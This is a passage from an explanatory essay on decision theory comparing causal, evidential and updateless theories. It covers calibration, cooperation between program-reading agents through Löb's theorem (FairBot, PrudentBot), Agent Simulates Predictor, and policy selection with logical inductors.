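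This definition lets us check whether the beliefs given to an agent are true of agents like it. In the earlier case of a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer, CDT agents who enjoy smoking all smoke, with or without the lesion. If they know this, they can't also believe that smoking is a sign of the lesion among agents like them. The beliefs given at the decision point are consistent, so the fault appears only when we put a CDT agent into the problem and work out what happens. Demski thinks it is unfair to misdescribe a situation to an agent and then blame it for choosing badly.

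He therefore requires the agent's beliefs to be calibrated, and defines calibration in two ways. Under observation calibration, whenever the problem consults a procedure after some observation, the beliefs the problem supplies must match how often each world results, given that observation, when the agent uses that procedure. If the observation never actually occurs, the beliefs are unconstrained. The definition therefore allows a predictor to ask what an agent would do on seeing two full boxes and, because of the answer, leave one empty.

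If we compare procedures by their average results in such problems, UDT does best. In counterfactual mugging, agents that pay when the coin lands tails do better on average, because they are rewarded when it lands heads. A UDT agent whose prior matches the problem's probabilities chooses the policy with the best average result, so no other procedure can do better.

Demski's other definition, subjective-state calibration, is stricter. It requires an agent's beliefs in a given state of mind to be accurate across all the occasions in the problem when the agent chooses in that state, including those a predictor only imagines. A predictor can therefore no longer imagine an agent that is certain it sees a full box, because the imagined box isn't real. An agent that seems to see a full box must allow that it may be imagined. That doubt can give even a CDT agent a reason to take one box, as in the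 earlier calculation about simulations. Updateful theories do well under this condition because the agent's current beliefs already contain what it needs to choose well.

Demski leans towards observation calibration because it seems more general. One can redescribe nearly every problem that meets the stricter condition as one that meets the looser one, but the reverse seems to require limits on what predictors can do. He says he might come to think the conditions are equally general. He also dislikes that the stricter definition has to include a view about how likely an agent is to be imagined.

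Demski acknowledges a drawback for UDT as well. For each observation-calibrated problem, there is a prior with which UDT performs best, but the problem doesn't supply that prior. CDT and EDT agents can choose from the decision point alone (with causal information for CDT), while a UDT agent must already have a prior. So Demski's argument doesn't identify one procedure that is best in every problem.

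The philosopher David Lewis, a defender of CDT, resisted conditions like these because he thought decision theory should also advise partly rational people, including those who don't know their own minds well. Demski replies that nobody designing an agent would introduce such flaws on purpose. This reply works for a designer, but Lewis was asking what someone who already has the flaws should do. Demski agrees that real agents are often badly mistaken, and would eventually like to replace calibration with guarantees about what agents can learn.

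Even if Demski is right about calibration, Schwarz's victim still has a problem. The blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, so a few people who would refuse still receive her demand, and they may understand their situation perfectly. Demski's method counts their ruin but gives it little weight because it is rare, but Schwarz asks what one of them should do now. Averaging over all the worlds the problem could produce answers him only if he already accepts that the choice should be judged by that average.

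### Decisions that work against one another

Demski has another argument that doesn't start from the designer's point of view. When we recognise an agent in nature, we see many parts serving related purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. An agent's decisions normally fit together in the same way, so good advice should not make them conflict. Demski suggests that a procedure involves such a conflict if some other procedure would be better by the agent's preferences at one decision point and no worse by its preferences at any other.

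Satan's Apple fits this description. Eve has the same preferences about apples and Eden at every offer, and she makes each choice to satisfy them. But by those preferences, taking every piece is worse than stopping after a hundred.

Schwarz rejects the premise that an agent's choices must combine well. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, he argues that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its future acts like someone else's. Two players who defect in a prisoner's dilemma would both prefer mutual cooperation, but neither can bring it about alone. One person's sequence of choices can go wrong in the same way, and Schwarz doesn't think this shows that any of them was irrational.

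Demski's test also doesn't always favour UDT. Suppose an agent in counterfactual mugging cares only about the world it turns out to be in. By its preferences after tails, paying is $100 worse than refusing, so switching from refusing to paying is not better for every decision point. Demski accepts that such an agent may refuse. He speculates that how the coin landed could be treated as part of the agent's uncertainty about what it ought to value, as in Geometric UDT, but says he hasn't worked out the details. If this is right, an agent can avoid conflicts among its own decisions without being fully updateless.

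Defenders of CDT and EDT must therefore accept that their theories can recommend acts that the agent would earlier have paid to prevent, and that an agent able to rewrite itself would often stop using them. Defenders of UDT must accept that their agent sometimes knowingly takes the worse of two available outcomes, and that this counts as winning only when judged by average success under the agent's prior. A theory's endorsement of itself settles the dispute only for someone who already evaluates decision procedures rather than single acts.

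The claim that agents converge on UDT can be true even if endorsing itself does not make a decision theory rational. The claim is a prediction about what agents will become, and a CDT agent that installs a policy of refusing blackmail will refuse whether or not refusing is rational. But the prediction depends on what the agent can change about itself and whom it expects to meet. An agent that fears only blackmailers could get the same protection from the sense of pride Schwarz describes, and it would still take both boxes if it met the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

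## When do two updateless agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma?

Even if every agent adopted UDT, they would still have conflicts. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a UDT agent cooperates only if its policy affects the other player's choice enough. That can happen because the two agents reason alike, or because they can read each other's programs.

### Cooperation by similarity

The argument from similarity is older than UDT. Anatol Rapoport made it in 1966, and *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) restates it with the payoffs used earlier (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when one player exploits the other). If both players are fully rational and know it, each can expect the other to reach the same decision, just as two good students who do the same sum get the same answer. Each therefore gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.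 Douglas Hofstadter later called this reasoning "superrationality".

The comparison with students is weaker than it looks, because two rational players would also agree if the right answer were to defect, as CDT implies. Shared rationality gives each player a reason to expect matching moves, but it doesn't show that either player's choice makes a difference to the other's.

Exact copies do have such a link, since one program determines both moves. Between agents that are only similar, the link can be stronger or weaker. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the moves match with probability p whichever move the agent makes, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3 − 2p, as in the earlier calculation for EDT agents choosing which program to install. Cooperating is therefore better when p is above 3/4.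 Against the 80% opponent, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting is worth 1.4.

However, p means different things in EDT and UDT. For an EDT agent, p is the probability that the other player makes a particular move given that the agent makes the same move. For a UDT agent, as Soares and Fallenstein describe it, p concerns what the other player would do if the agent's algorithm returned that move. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 10 instead of 3, p would have to be above 10/11.

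Counting how often two agents' moves match is the wrong way to estimate p. Suppose two agents each defect in 95% of their games, at random and independently. Their moves match about 90% of the time, but an agent that cooperates still meets a cooperator only 5% of the time. Cooperating is then worth 0.1 and defecting is worth 1.1. In general, if the other player would cooperate with probability a when the agent cooperates and b when it defects, cooperating is worth 2a and defecting is worth 1 + 2b. The agent should cooperate only if doing so raises the probability that the other player cooperates by more than 0.5.

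Being predictable isn't enough either. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI system in a prisoner's dilemma with its programmers, who can predict its move with 90% accuracy. The system should cooperate if the programmers copy the move they predict, since p is then 0.9, but it should defect if they defect regardless of their prediction.

### Where would p come from?

In the 80% case, the problem description supplies p, but two UDT agents built by different teams have no such description. If both programs are deterministic, they make the same pair of moves every time they play this game. So p must express how likely one program would be to return "cooperate" if the other did, and likewise for "defect", rather than a frequency over repeated runs. Each program has only one output, so one of these suppositions must be false, which is the problem of logical counterfactuals again.

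Soares and Fallenstein explain that a theory of p would have to let an agent recognise its own algorithm in an opponent's code, even if the opponent's designers had used another programming language or deliberately obscured it. The theory would also have to cover opponents that are not perfect copies, including those that act on an imperfect model of the agent and any whose algorithms correlate with the agent's without referring to it. The agent would need to know how changing one algorithm's output affects the others, and nobody has a general account of that.

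Conditioning on the choice, as Dai would prefer to do, raises a related difficulty. An agent that has worked out that its program won't return "cooperate" gives cooperation a probability of zero, which leaves the usual formula for conditional probability undefined. An agent that hasn't worked this out can still have a value for p, but that value comes from its prior over mathematical facts, so two UDT agents may disagree about how similar they are. If one sets p at 0.8 and the other at 0.7, the first cooperates and the second defects.

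### Programs that recognise themselves

Howard avoided these difficulties by changing the prisoner's dilemma into a program game. He imagined a tournament between computer programs, each of which receives its opponent's code as input before it moves. The idea of studying players who can read each other's code came from the economist Ken Binmore, who thought that cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma was irrational.

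If two programs each simulate the other to see what it does, neither ever finishes, because each has to simulate the other simulating it. Howard's alternative, which he calls MIRROR, compares the opponent's text with its own. It cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. Howard prints a working version in BASIC, which shows that a program can recognise its own text.

Suppose five MIRRORs and five programs that always defect enter the tournament, and each plays every other program once. A defector scores 1 against each of its nine opponents, for a total of 9. A MIRROR scores 2 against each of the other four MIRRORs and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

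*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the idea its standard form. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing which programs to submit. Two copies of MIRROR form a program equilibrium. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match and the remaining MIRROR defects, so the player who changed gets at most 1 instead of 2.

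This argument doesn't depend on UDT. A player who submits MIRROR causes the other program to cooperate, because the other program reads what the player submitted. So if a CDT agent can rewrite itself before its opponent reads its code, and expects the opponent to be a MIRROR, it has an ordinary causal reason to become one too. This is the exception noted earlier to the rule that separately built CDT agents install defectors. CDT agents can't cooperate while still using CDT, and an opponent that has read their code can foresee that they will defect. Critch (2016) observes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that a program in such a game benefits from its cooperation because the opponent reads its code before the program moves.

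MIRROR's weakness is that even tiny differences between two programs' text prevent cooperation. Howard notes that adding a few spaces to one line creates a new type of program that cooperates with copies of itself but not with copies of the original. The economist Preston McAfee had independently found the same strategy in 1984 but expressed it as a formula in mathematical logic, so his program and Howard's would have defected against each other.

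Several changes would partly fix this problem. Howard suggests comparing only the subroutines that the programs use for the prisoner's dilemma, so that the programs can differ in every other way. Nakayama defines a "kinship-recognizing program", which also cooperates with programs similar to itself. A designer could also give the program a list of acceptable opponents, but then the designers would have to anticipate one another. Two UDT agents whose designers never coordinated would be unlikely to pass any test of this kind.

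### Cooperation by proof

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. The paper's program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. It looks for the proof in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about what programs do. As long as everything PA proves is true, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

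Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this result is harder to see. Each program's proof search seems to depend on the outcome of the other's, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got the answer wrong at first.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for the statement that PA proves φ. Löb's theorem is that

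if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means that if PA proves φ, then φ is true. Anyone who trusts PA believes this for every φ, but by Löb's theorem, PA can prove it only when it can also prove φ itself. For example, if φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA does not prove 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. If PA could prove this, it would also prove 0 = 1.

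Now take two FairBots with different code. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. The proof runs as follows:

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if A is provable, and FairBot 1 cooperates if B is provable. PA can verify this from their code, so it proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. Therefore, if A and B are both provable, they are both true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
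3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Combining the last two steps gives □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. This has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" as φ. So PA proves "A and B".

Since a proof of B exists, FairBot 1 finds it and cooperates. FairBot 2 likewise finds a proof of A and cooperates. The programs don't need to have the same text. They can be written in different programming languages and can even, within limits, search for proofs in different formal systems. LaVictoire and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who first proved it in an unpublished draft.

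The two FairBots are also in equilibrium. A player who replaces one of them can't get more than 2, because the other never cooperates with a defector. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives this formally.

The outcome depends on which move requires a proof. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) define a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, even though their rule looks more generous than FairBot's. The same five steps still hold with "defects" in place of "cooperates", so each program finds a proof that the other will defect.

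FairBot's one fault is that it cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, getting 2 when it could get 3. LaVictoire and colleagues propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot searches for this second proof in a stronger system, PA plus an axiom that PA is consistent, because PA alone isn't enough when the opponent is FairBot. FairBot defects against a constant defector only because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. PA can't prove that no such proof exists, since proving that any statement is unprovable in PA would also prove PA consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators.

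These programs have unlimited time to search for proofs, which no real program has. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and uses it to show that FairBots with limits on proof length cooperate with each other if the limits are high enough. His theorem also covers agents whose code and limits differ, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will. LaVictoire and colleagues claim that all their results have versions with limited proof length, but Critch and colleagues think it is still unclear whether existing logic can establish them for every agent of this kind. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have since written proofs of this form of cooperation in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step.

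The basic case is therefore mathematically proven, but it is not yet clear that the result applies to realistic agents. When LaVictoire and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, they answer "no, not yet". They point out that the players in their model exchange code with perfect reliability, and that even the finite versions might need impossibly long computations.

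### UDT agents that search for proofs

FairBot has no utility function, and its designers wrote its condition for cooperating into it, so it is not a UDT agent. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that chooses an act from the payoffs by searching for proofs. The agent goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst. For each payoff, it looks for an act such that PA proves the agent will get that payoff if its program returns that act. It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof.

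Against a copy, the agent first looks for a proof that some act leads to a payoff of 3. It finds none, because it can't get 3 by cooperating, and if it defects, so does its copy. It then tries 2 and finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, because the copy will cooperate as well, so it cooperates. The agent needs no value for p, since the proof establishes how the two moves are connected.

A search like this could go wrong because a false statement implies everything. If PA proved that the agent will not cooperate, it would also prove that cooperating leads to a payoff of 3. Soares and Fallenstein show that the algorithm makes this mistake when it evaluates another program, such as one that always returns the same act, but not when it evaluates itself. If PA proved that the agent won't perform some act, the agent would find a proof that this act leads to the best payoff. It would then perform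 either that act, contradicting PA, or another act that provably leads to the best payoff.

Two UDT agents can cooperate even when their code differs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), from the same project as FairBot, defines a modal agent as one whose move depends only on what it can prove about how its opponent moves against it and against certain simpler agents. The paper shows that letting such agents use proofs about their own moves adds nothing, so the proof-searching UDT agent counts as a modal agent in this game. It also shows that how two modal agents play against each other depends only on the logical formulas that describe their rules. So two UDT agents that use the same proof system and search in the same order cooperate, as exact copies would, even if their programs are in different languages. This improves on MIRROR, but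 it still requires the agents to follow the same rule.

UDT agents can't cooperate with as many programs as FairBot can. Barasz and colleagues also prove a theorem about modal agents that, like this version of UDT, don't consider how their opponent would treat simpler agents. If PA proves that such an agent cooperates with FairBot, the agent must also cooperate with unconditional cooperators. The UDT agent defects against unconditional cooperators because it can prove that defecting gives it a payoff of 3. PA therefore doesn't prove that the UDT agent cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot defects against it.

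The search also fails when the connection between the moves is uncertain. Against the opponent that matches the agent 80% of the time, PA can't prove that cooperating leads to 2, because sometimes it leads to 0. A UDT agent would need to compare expected utilities instead, which again requires p.

### Equilibria with and without cooperation

Even when programs can read each other perfectly, cooperation is only one of the possible equilibria. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium exists for every combination of payoffs that meets two conditions. The players must be able to produce the payoffs by choosing their moves independently, at random if necessary, and each player must get at least the lowest payoff the other players could force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1, which a player can guarantee by defecting.

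To reach such a combination, both players submit the same text. It prescribes a strategy for each of them if the texts match and defection if they don't. Anyone who submits a different text then gets at most 1. The following agreements are all equilibria:

| Strategies if the texts match | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Row cooperates, Column cooperates 75% of the time | 1.5 | 2.25 | yes |
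| Each cooperates 50% of the time | 1.5 | 1.5 | no |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | no |

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) notes that Tennenholtz's general proof relies on comparing texts, so it has the same fragility as MIRROR. But if both players submit programs that always defect, neither can get more than 1 by submitting a different program, so mutual defection is an equilibrium however the programs are written.

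There is some reason to expect players to leave mutual defection. A player who switches from constant defection to FairBot still gets 1 against a constant defector, and gets 2 instead of 1 against another FairBot. In a tournament like Howard's, a single MIRROR among nine defectors gets 9, as they do, but two MIRRORs among eight defectors get 10 each while the defectors still get 9. Cooperators could therefore spread from small numbers.

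But a player that is certain of meeting a constant defector gains nothing by switching, so mutual defection can persist. Whether a UDT agent would switch depends on its prior. Suppose it must submit either FairBot or a constant defector, and its prior allows for three kinds of opponent: FairBots, constant defectors, and perverse programs that cooperate only with constant defectors. Submitting FairBot gains 1 against a FairBot, makes no difference against a constant defector, and loses 2 against a perverse program. The agent therefore submits FairBot only if it thinks FairBots are more than twice as likely as perverse programs. If two UDT agents both think otherwise, they submit constant defectors and get 1 each, even though each could have read the other's code.

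## When do two updateless agents defect on each other?

The agents in that example defected because of what they believed about the programs they might meet. Two UDT agents can also defect on each other when each knows exactly which program it faces. One may work out the other's move before settling on a policy, their programs may differ slightly, or they may reason badly about the moves they don't make.

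### An agent that can compute the prediction

In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed Agent Simulates Predictor, the variant of Newcomb's problem discussed earlier. Vladimir Slepnev's *Example decision theory problem* (2011) introduced it to LessWrong, where Drescher explained that he had distilled it from prisoner's dilemmas that Dai and others were already discussing. The agent can fully simulate the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent, so she relies on what she knows about its decision theory and abilities.

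An agent that uses the prediction takes both boxes and gets only $1,000, and UDT doesn't stop an agent from using it. Under UDT, an agent chooses a policy without using its observations, but this agent calculated the prediction by running the predictor's program instead of observing it. The agent's prior assigns probability 1 to every mathematical fact it can prove, including the prediction. That probability stays at 1 whichever act the agent conditions on, so the contents of box B look fixed and taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The predictor can follow this argument without simulating anything, and leave box B empty. A person who couldn't run the predictor's program might take one box and get the million.

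Slepnev restated the problem in terms of proofs. The agent generates every proof up to some length and picks the act with the highest payoff it has proved. The predictor searches only much shorter proofs, but she has an extra axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent. She knows the agent will find out the amount X in box B. The agent will then prove that taking one box brings X and that taking both brings X + $1,000. It would take one box only if it had also proved that one box brings more than X + $1,000. If it then took one box, its system would be inconsistent, because it would have proved two different payoffs for something that really happened. Her axiom rules this out, so she predicts that the agent will take both.

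A commenter thought the extra axiom gave the predictor an unfair advantage, since the agent can't have a matching axiom about the predictor's system without making both systems inconsistent. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a later forum post, shows how much the outcome depends on who has the stronger axioms. It compares two versions of the problem using Peano arithmetic (PA) and the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC), which are strong enough to prove that PA is sound.

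In one version, the agent searches for ZFC proofs up to a fixed length, while the predictor searches for PA proofs without limit. The agent can prove that it will take one box if the predictor finds a proof that the agent will do so. It can also prove the converse, because its own search is finite and PA can trace every step. The agent can therefore prove that box B is full if and only if it takes one box, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

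The other version swaps the two searches. Now the predictor's search is finite, so the agent can trace it in PA and find out what is in the box. Whether the box is full or empty, the agent proves that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than the box contains, and takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent will do this, so the predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty.

Only the agent in the successful version can prove that the predictor is right about it. A commenter suggested that taking both boxes might therefore be correct for the other agent, since as far as it can tell the predictor's axioms may be inconsistent. But the commenter still found it worrying that this agent proves that taking one box brings nothing, instead of proving that it brings the million.

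Another objection is that the problem is badly posed. A commenter on Slepnev's post argued that the world should respond only to an agent's policy, not to the theory that produced it. The fairness assumption of Demski, Hsia and Rapoport has a similar purpose. But the predictor reasons about the agent's theory only to work out what the agent will do, and she rewards any agent she can tell will take one box. The objection is stronger for agents whose reasoning she can't follow. If such an agent took one box, she might find no proof either way, and another commenter pointed out that the problem doesn't specify what she does in that case.

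### The same failure in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two UDT agents with unequal computing power play the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The fast agent can compute the slow agent's move. The slow agent can't run the fast agent's program, but it can reason about how that program makes decisions.

If the fast agent computes the slow agent's move and then takes it as known, it defects, since defecting brings one more unit whatever the slow agent does. The slow agent foresees this, so it expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Both defect, and each gets 1.

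The fast agent could have done better by choosing a policy before computing anything. It has four policies, since it can answer each of the slow agent's moves in two ways. The slow agent can work out which policy the fast agent has and choose its best reply:

| Fast agent's policy | Slow agent's best reply | Fast agent's payoff | Slow agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the slow agent's move | cooperate | 2 | 2 |
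| Always defect | defect | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | defect | 0 | 3 |
| Do the opposite | defect | 0 | 3 |

Matching the slow agent's move is the fast agent's best policy, and it leads to mutual cooperation. A fast agent that waits until it knows the slow agent's move overlooks this policy because it then compares only its own two moves. The slow agent makes no mistake in either case, since defecting is its best reply to an opponent that will defect regardless. Waiting violates the assumption that a UDT agent chooses its policy before the other player's move is settled.

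Self-modification doesn't necessarily help. If the slow agent reasons about the program the fast agent started with, the fast agent believes that installing a new program won't change the slow agent's move, so it would either install one that defects or keep its current program. Either way, the fast agent is then content with how it decides, but the outcome is still wasteful.

An agent can also fail by treating itself as the first mover. One forum participant reported writing a version of UDT that defected against an opponent it knew to be using the same procedure. In the game, Alice moves first, and Bob then moves without seeing what she did. Alice, using this procedure, reasoned that if she had committed to cooperating, Bob would have known and defected, so she should defect. She modelled Bob as choosing the best reply to her commitment, although he was using the same procedure as she was.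 The participant knew that an exception for symmetric games would solve the problem, but thought it would be brittle.

### A demand game

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, another forum post, starts from a different game, which Slepnev described in 2011 and Soares and Fallenstein retell. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human perfectly.

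The human doesn't know exactly how UDT works but has heard that it is very good at prediction. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, since 1 is better than nothing. He does so, the agent writes 1, and the human gets nine times as much as the agent. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent.

In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best reply to either move. The demand game is more like Chicken, because a player does best by demanding less when the opponent demands more. The best reply to 9 is 1, and the best reply to 3 is 7. This difference matters for claims about Pareto optimality. In the demand game, the human and the agent share all $10, so the outcome is Pareto optimal even though the agent does badly, since neither could get more without the other getting less. In the prisoner's dilemma between the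 fast and slow agents, the same kind of reasoning leaves both players worse off than if they had both cooperated.

### Updating on mathematics

A defender of UDT can reply, like the proponent in the comment thread described earlier, that the fast agent is only partly updateless, because it ignores what it sees but still uses what it calculates. If box B were transparent and full, a UDT agent would leave the $1,000 behind. An agent that can simulate the predictor knows the contents of an opaque box just as well, so it seems arbitrary to treat the two cases differently.

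Logical updatelessness removes the difference. The agent starts with a prior that is uncertain about mathematics as well as the world, treats the results of certain calculations as observations, and chooses a policy for responding to them. The fast agent's prior would then be uncertain about what the slow agent's program returns, and would allow that output to depend on the fast agent's policy. The fast agent would compare all four policies and choose to match.

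The same idea applies to counterfactual mugging if Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical question, such as whether a distant digit of π is even. An agent that works out the digit before choosing its policy refuses to pay if the answer goes against it, but a logically updateless agent pays because its prior gives both odd and even some probability.

This version of UDT is much harder to define than the original. Ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it provides no prior for an agent that hasn't yet done the calculations. The agent also needs to do some calculations to compare its policies, so a definition has to specify which ones it does before choosing a policy and which it does afterwards.

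### Choosing a policy early

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) proposed drawing the line by computing time. His agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them as it runs. It works like a market where programs bet on which statements are true. Let Pₙ be the inductor's beliefs after n steps. The agent chooses its policy after m = f(n) steps, where m is much smaller than n. If f is the logarithm to base 2, for example, an agent that has about a million steps chooses its policy after 20.

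The agent's early beliefs, Pₘ, choose a policy π, which is a program that takes the later beliefs Pₙ as input and returns an act. The agent picks the π with the highest value of

Eₘ[U | the agent's policy is π],

and then performs the act π(Pₙ). It occasionally tries a random policy instead, so that it can learn what other policies lead to.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, suppose the predictor runs the inductor for g(n) steps, where g(n) is less than n. The agent can still find out what she predicts, but if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), she can work out which policy it chose. The agent's early beliefs account for this, so it picks a policy of taking one box. It also pays in counterfactual mugging if the mathematical question is too hard to answer within f(n) steps. The agent can use everything it learns later, except where its policy rules that out.

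Demski was less sure about the prisoner's dilemma. He guessed that agents of this kind might adopt a strategy he called NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the probability that the other player will cooperate. Two NicerBots push each other's estimates up until both nearly always cooperate. But they are not in equilibrium. Suppose a NicerBot adds one percentage point to its estimate, and its opponent cooperates with probability q, choosing at random and independently. As long as q is at most 0.99, the opponent's expected payoff is

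1 + 2(q + 0.01) − q = 1.02 + q,

so it does best by cooperating 99% of the time. It then gets 2.01, and the NicerBot gets 1.98. Demski thought the players might hover around this strategy without settling on it, and that the game would probably change dramatically if the two agents had different functions f.

He called policy selection a "dirty trick" because it works only if someone chooses f carefully. The agent has to wait until its beliefs are sensible, but must choose its policy before it learns whatever it needs to ignore. In one of his examples, a creator builds an agent to plant flowers and runs it only if she can predict that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. Policy selection gives the right answer if the agent chooses its policy before it knows that it exists, but it may be able to infer that from some basic axioms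 about itself.

The fast agent in the prisoner's dilemma has the same difficulty. Suppose that when it chooses its policy, it assigns probability s to the slow agent responding to that policy and probability 1 − s to the slow agent cooperating no matter what. Matching is worth 2 in either case. Always defecting is worth 1 against an opponent that responds and 3 against one that always cooperates, so its expected value is 3 − 2s. The fast agent therefore commits to matching only if s is above one half. If its early estimate of s is 0.3, it commits to defecting, the slow agent works this out and defects too, and each gets 1. With more thought, the fast agent would have estimated s better, but it might also have learned the slow agent's move.

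In a comment on Demski's post, Richard Ngo suggested adding another stage, in which even earlier beliefs decide how to use the early ones. Martín Soto replied that this may help in particular cases but doesn't remove the trade-off. Each earlier stage protects the agent from more facts but also makes the first decision sillier. An agent can know exactly which facts to ignore only if it has already thought about them, and so updated on them, or if it was lucky with its prior. Soto concluded that no general solution exists and that people should ask which priors work well in the actual world.

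Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for counterfactual muggings and similar problems at the start and decide then how to respond. Demski answered that an inductor couldn't recognise them when it has barely started running.

### Agents that are almost copies

Two agents can defect on each other even if they have equal computing power. FDT agents cooperate with exact copies because one algorithm determines both moves, but according to an argument posted on LessWrong in 2022, realistic agents might never meet that condition.

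Real agents could not carry out the whole calculation that UDT or FDT requires, so they would have to take shortcuts, such as sampling some of the possible outcomes, using approximate values for numbers like π, or following rules of thumb when a planning problem is too hard. Two agents would probably take different shortcuts, so they would run different algorithms even if both were trying to do what ideal FDT recommends.

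In a graph of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares use, each agent's algorithm then has its own node, and both nodes lie downstream of a node for the ideal theory. An FDT agent considers what would happen if its own node had a different value, which would affect only what lies downstream of that node. The other agent's algorithm isn't downstream of it, so the FDT agent treats the other agent's move as fixed and defects. The other agent does the same, and each gets 1. This resembles the dilemma of the guard and the inmate, but choosing a whole policy doesn't solve it, because the two agents' policies now come from different algorithms.

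The agents might happen to use exactly the same shortcuts. Suppose an FDT agent assigns this probability e and thinks that otherwise its choice has no effect on the other agent. Changing its output from "defect" to "cooperate" then raises the probability that the other agent cooperates by e. With the usual payoffs, it cooperates only if e is greater than 0.5. But e would usually be tiny, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory.

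The argument applies less clearly to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor models the agent itself, including its shortcuts, her model depends on the agent's algorithm, and an FDT agent takes one box. If she is only a good psychologist with a rough theory of what people like the agent do, an FDT agent might take both boxes.

### Conditioning instead of intervening

According to the 2022 argument, the agent should condition on its choice, as Dai preferred, instead of intervening on a node. The agent's output is then evidence about what the ideal theory recommends, and so about what the other agent will do.

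Suppose each agent does what the ideal theory recommends 90% of the time, with independent errors, and neither knows what the theory recommends in this game. If an agent thinks "cooperate" and "defect" are equally likely to be the recommendation, its move matches the other agent's with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, whichever move it makes. Cooperating is therefore worth 1.64 and defecting 1.36, so both agents aim to cooperate. If each were right only 80% of the time, the probability of a match would fall to 0.68, making cooperating worth 1.36 and defecting 1.64. In this example, the agents must be right more than about 85% of the time for cooperating to be worth more, but they don't need to be identical.

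However, the evidence is useful only while the agent is uncertain about the ideal recommendation. If the agent works out that the recommendation is to cooperate, it expects the other agent to cooperate 90% of the time whatever it does itself, so defecting is worth one unit more. The independence that simplified the calculation also means that knowing the recommendation removes the correlation. To keep cooperating, the agent would have to choose its policy before working out what its theory recommends, which again requires logical updatelessness.

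Conditioning can also mislead an agent about acts it almost never performs. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is nearly certain to choose a bad act and would choose the best one only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. When the agent conditions on choosing the best act, it infers that it is probably damaged and would pay a lot to have itself reset, so the best act looks bad.

Conditioning doesn't guarantee that two agents will be similar enough to cooperate, either. In the 2022 argument's example, two developers start their AI systems with different simple principles and let the systems improve themselves. The systems might converge on similar methods, or small early differences might grow, and it isn't obvious which is more likely. An agent with more computing power might also have to give up accuracy to reason in the same way as a weaker one. The argument's conclusion is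 therefore only that anyone who wants an updateless theory to cooperate reliably with similar opponents should prefer conditioning, other things being equal.

A defender of FDT could instead let the agent intervene on the node for the ideal theory. Both agents are trying to follow that theory, so a change there would affect both moves. This is called "hacky" in the 2022 argument, since the agent isn't running the ideal theory and it is unclear why it should reason as though it controlled the theory's output.

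One commenter replied that the argument takes the rules for these graphs too seriously. People add logical nodes to a causal model to get a practical picture of what happens when they decide, and different agents may reasonably draw different pictures. On this view, an agent that meets a near-copy can represent both of them with a single node if doing so predicts the other's behaviour well enough.

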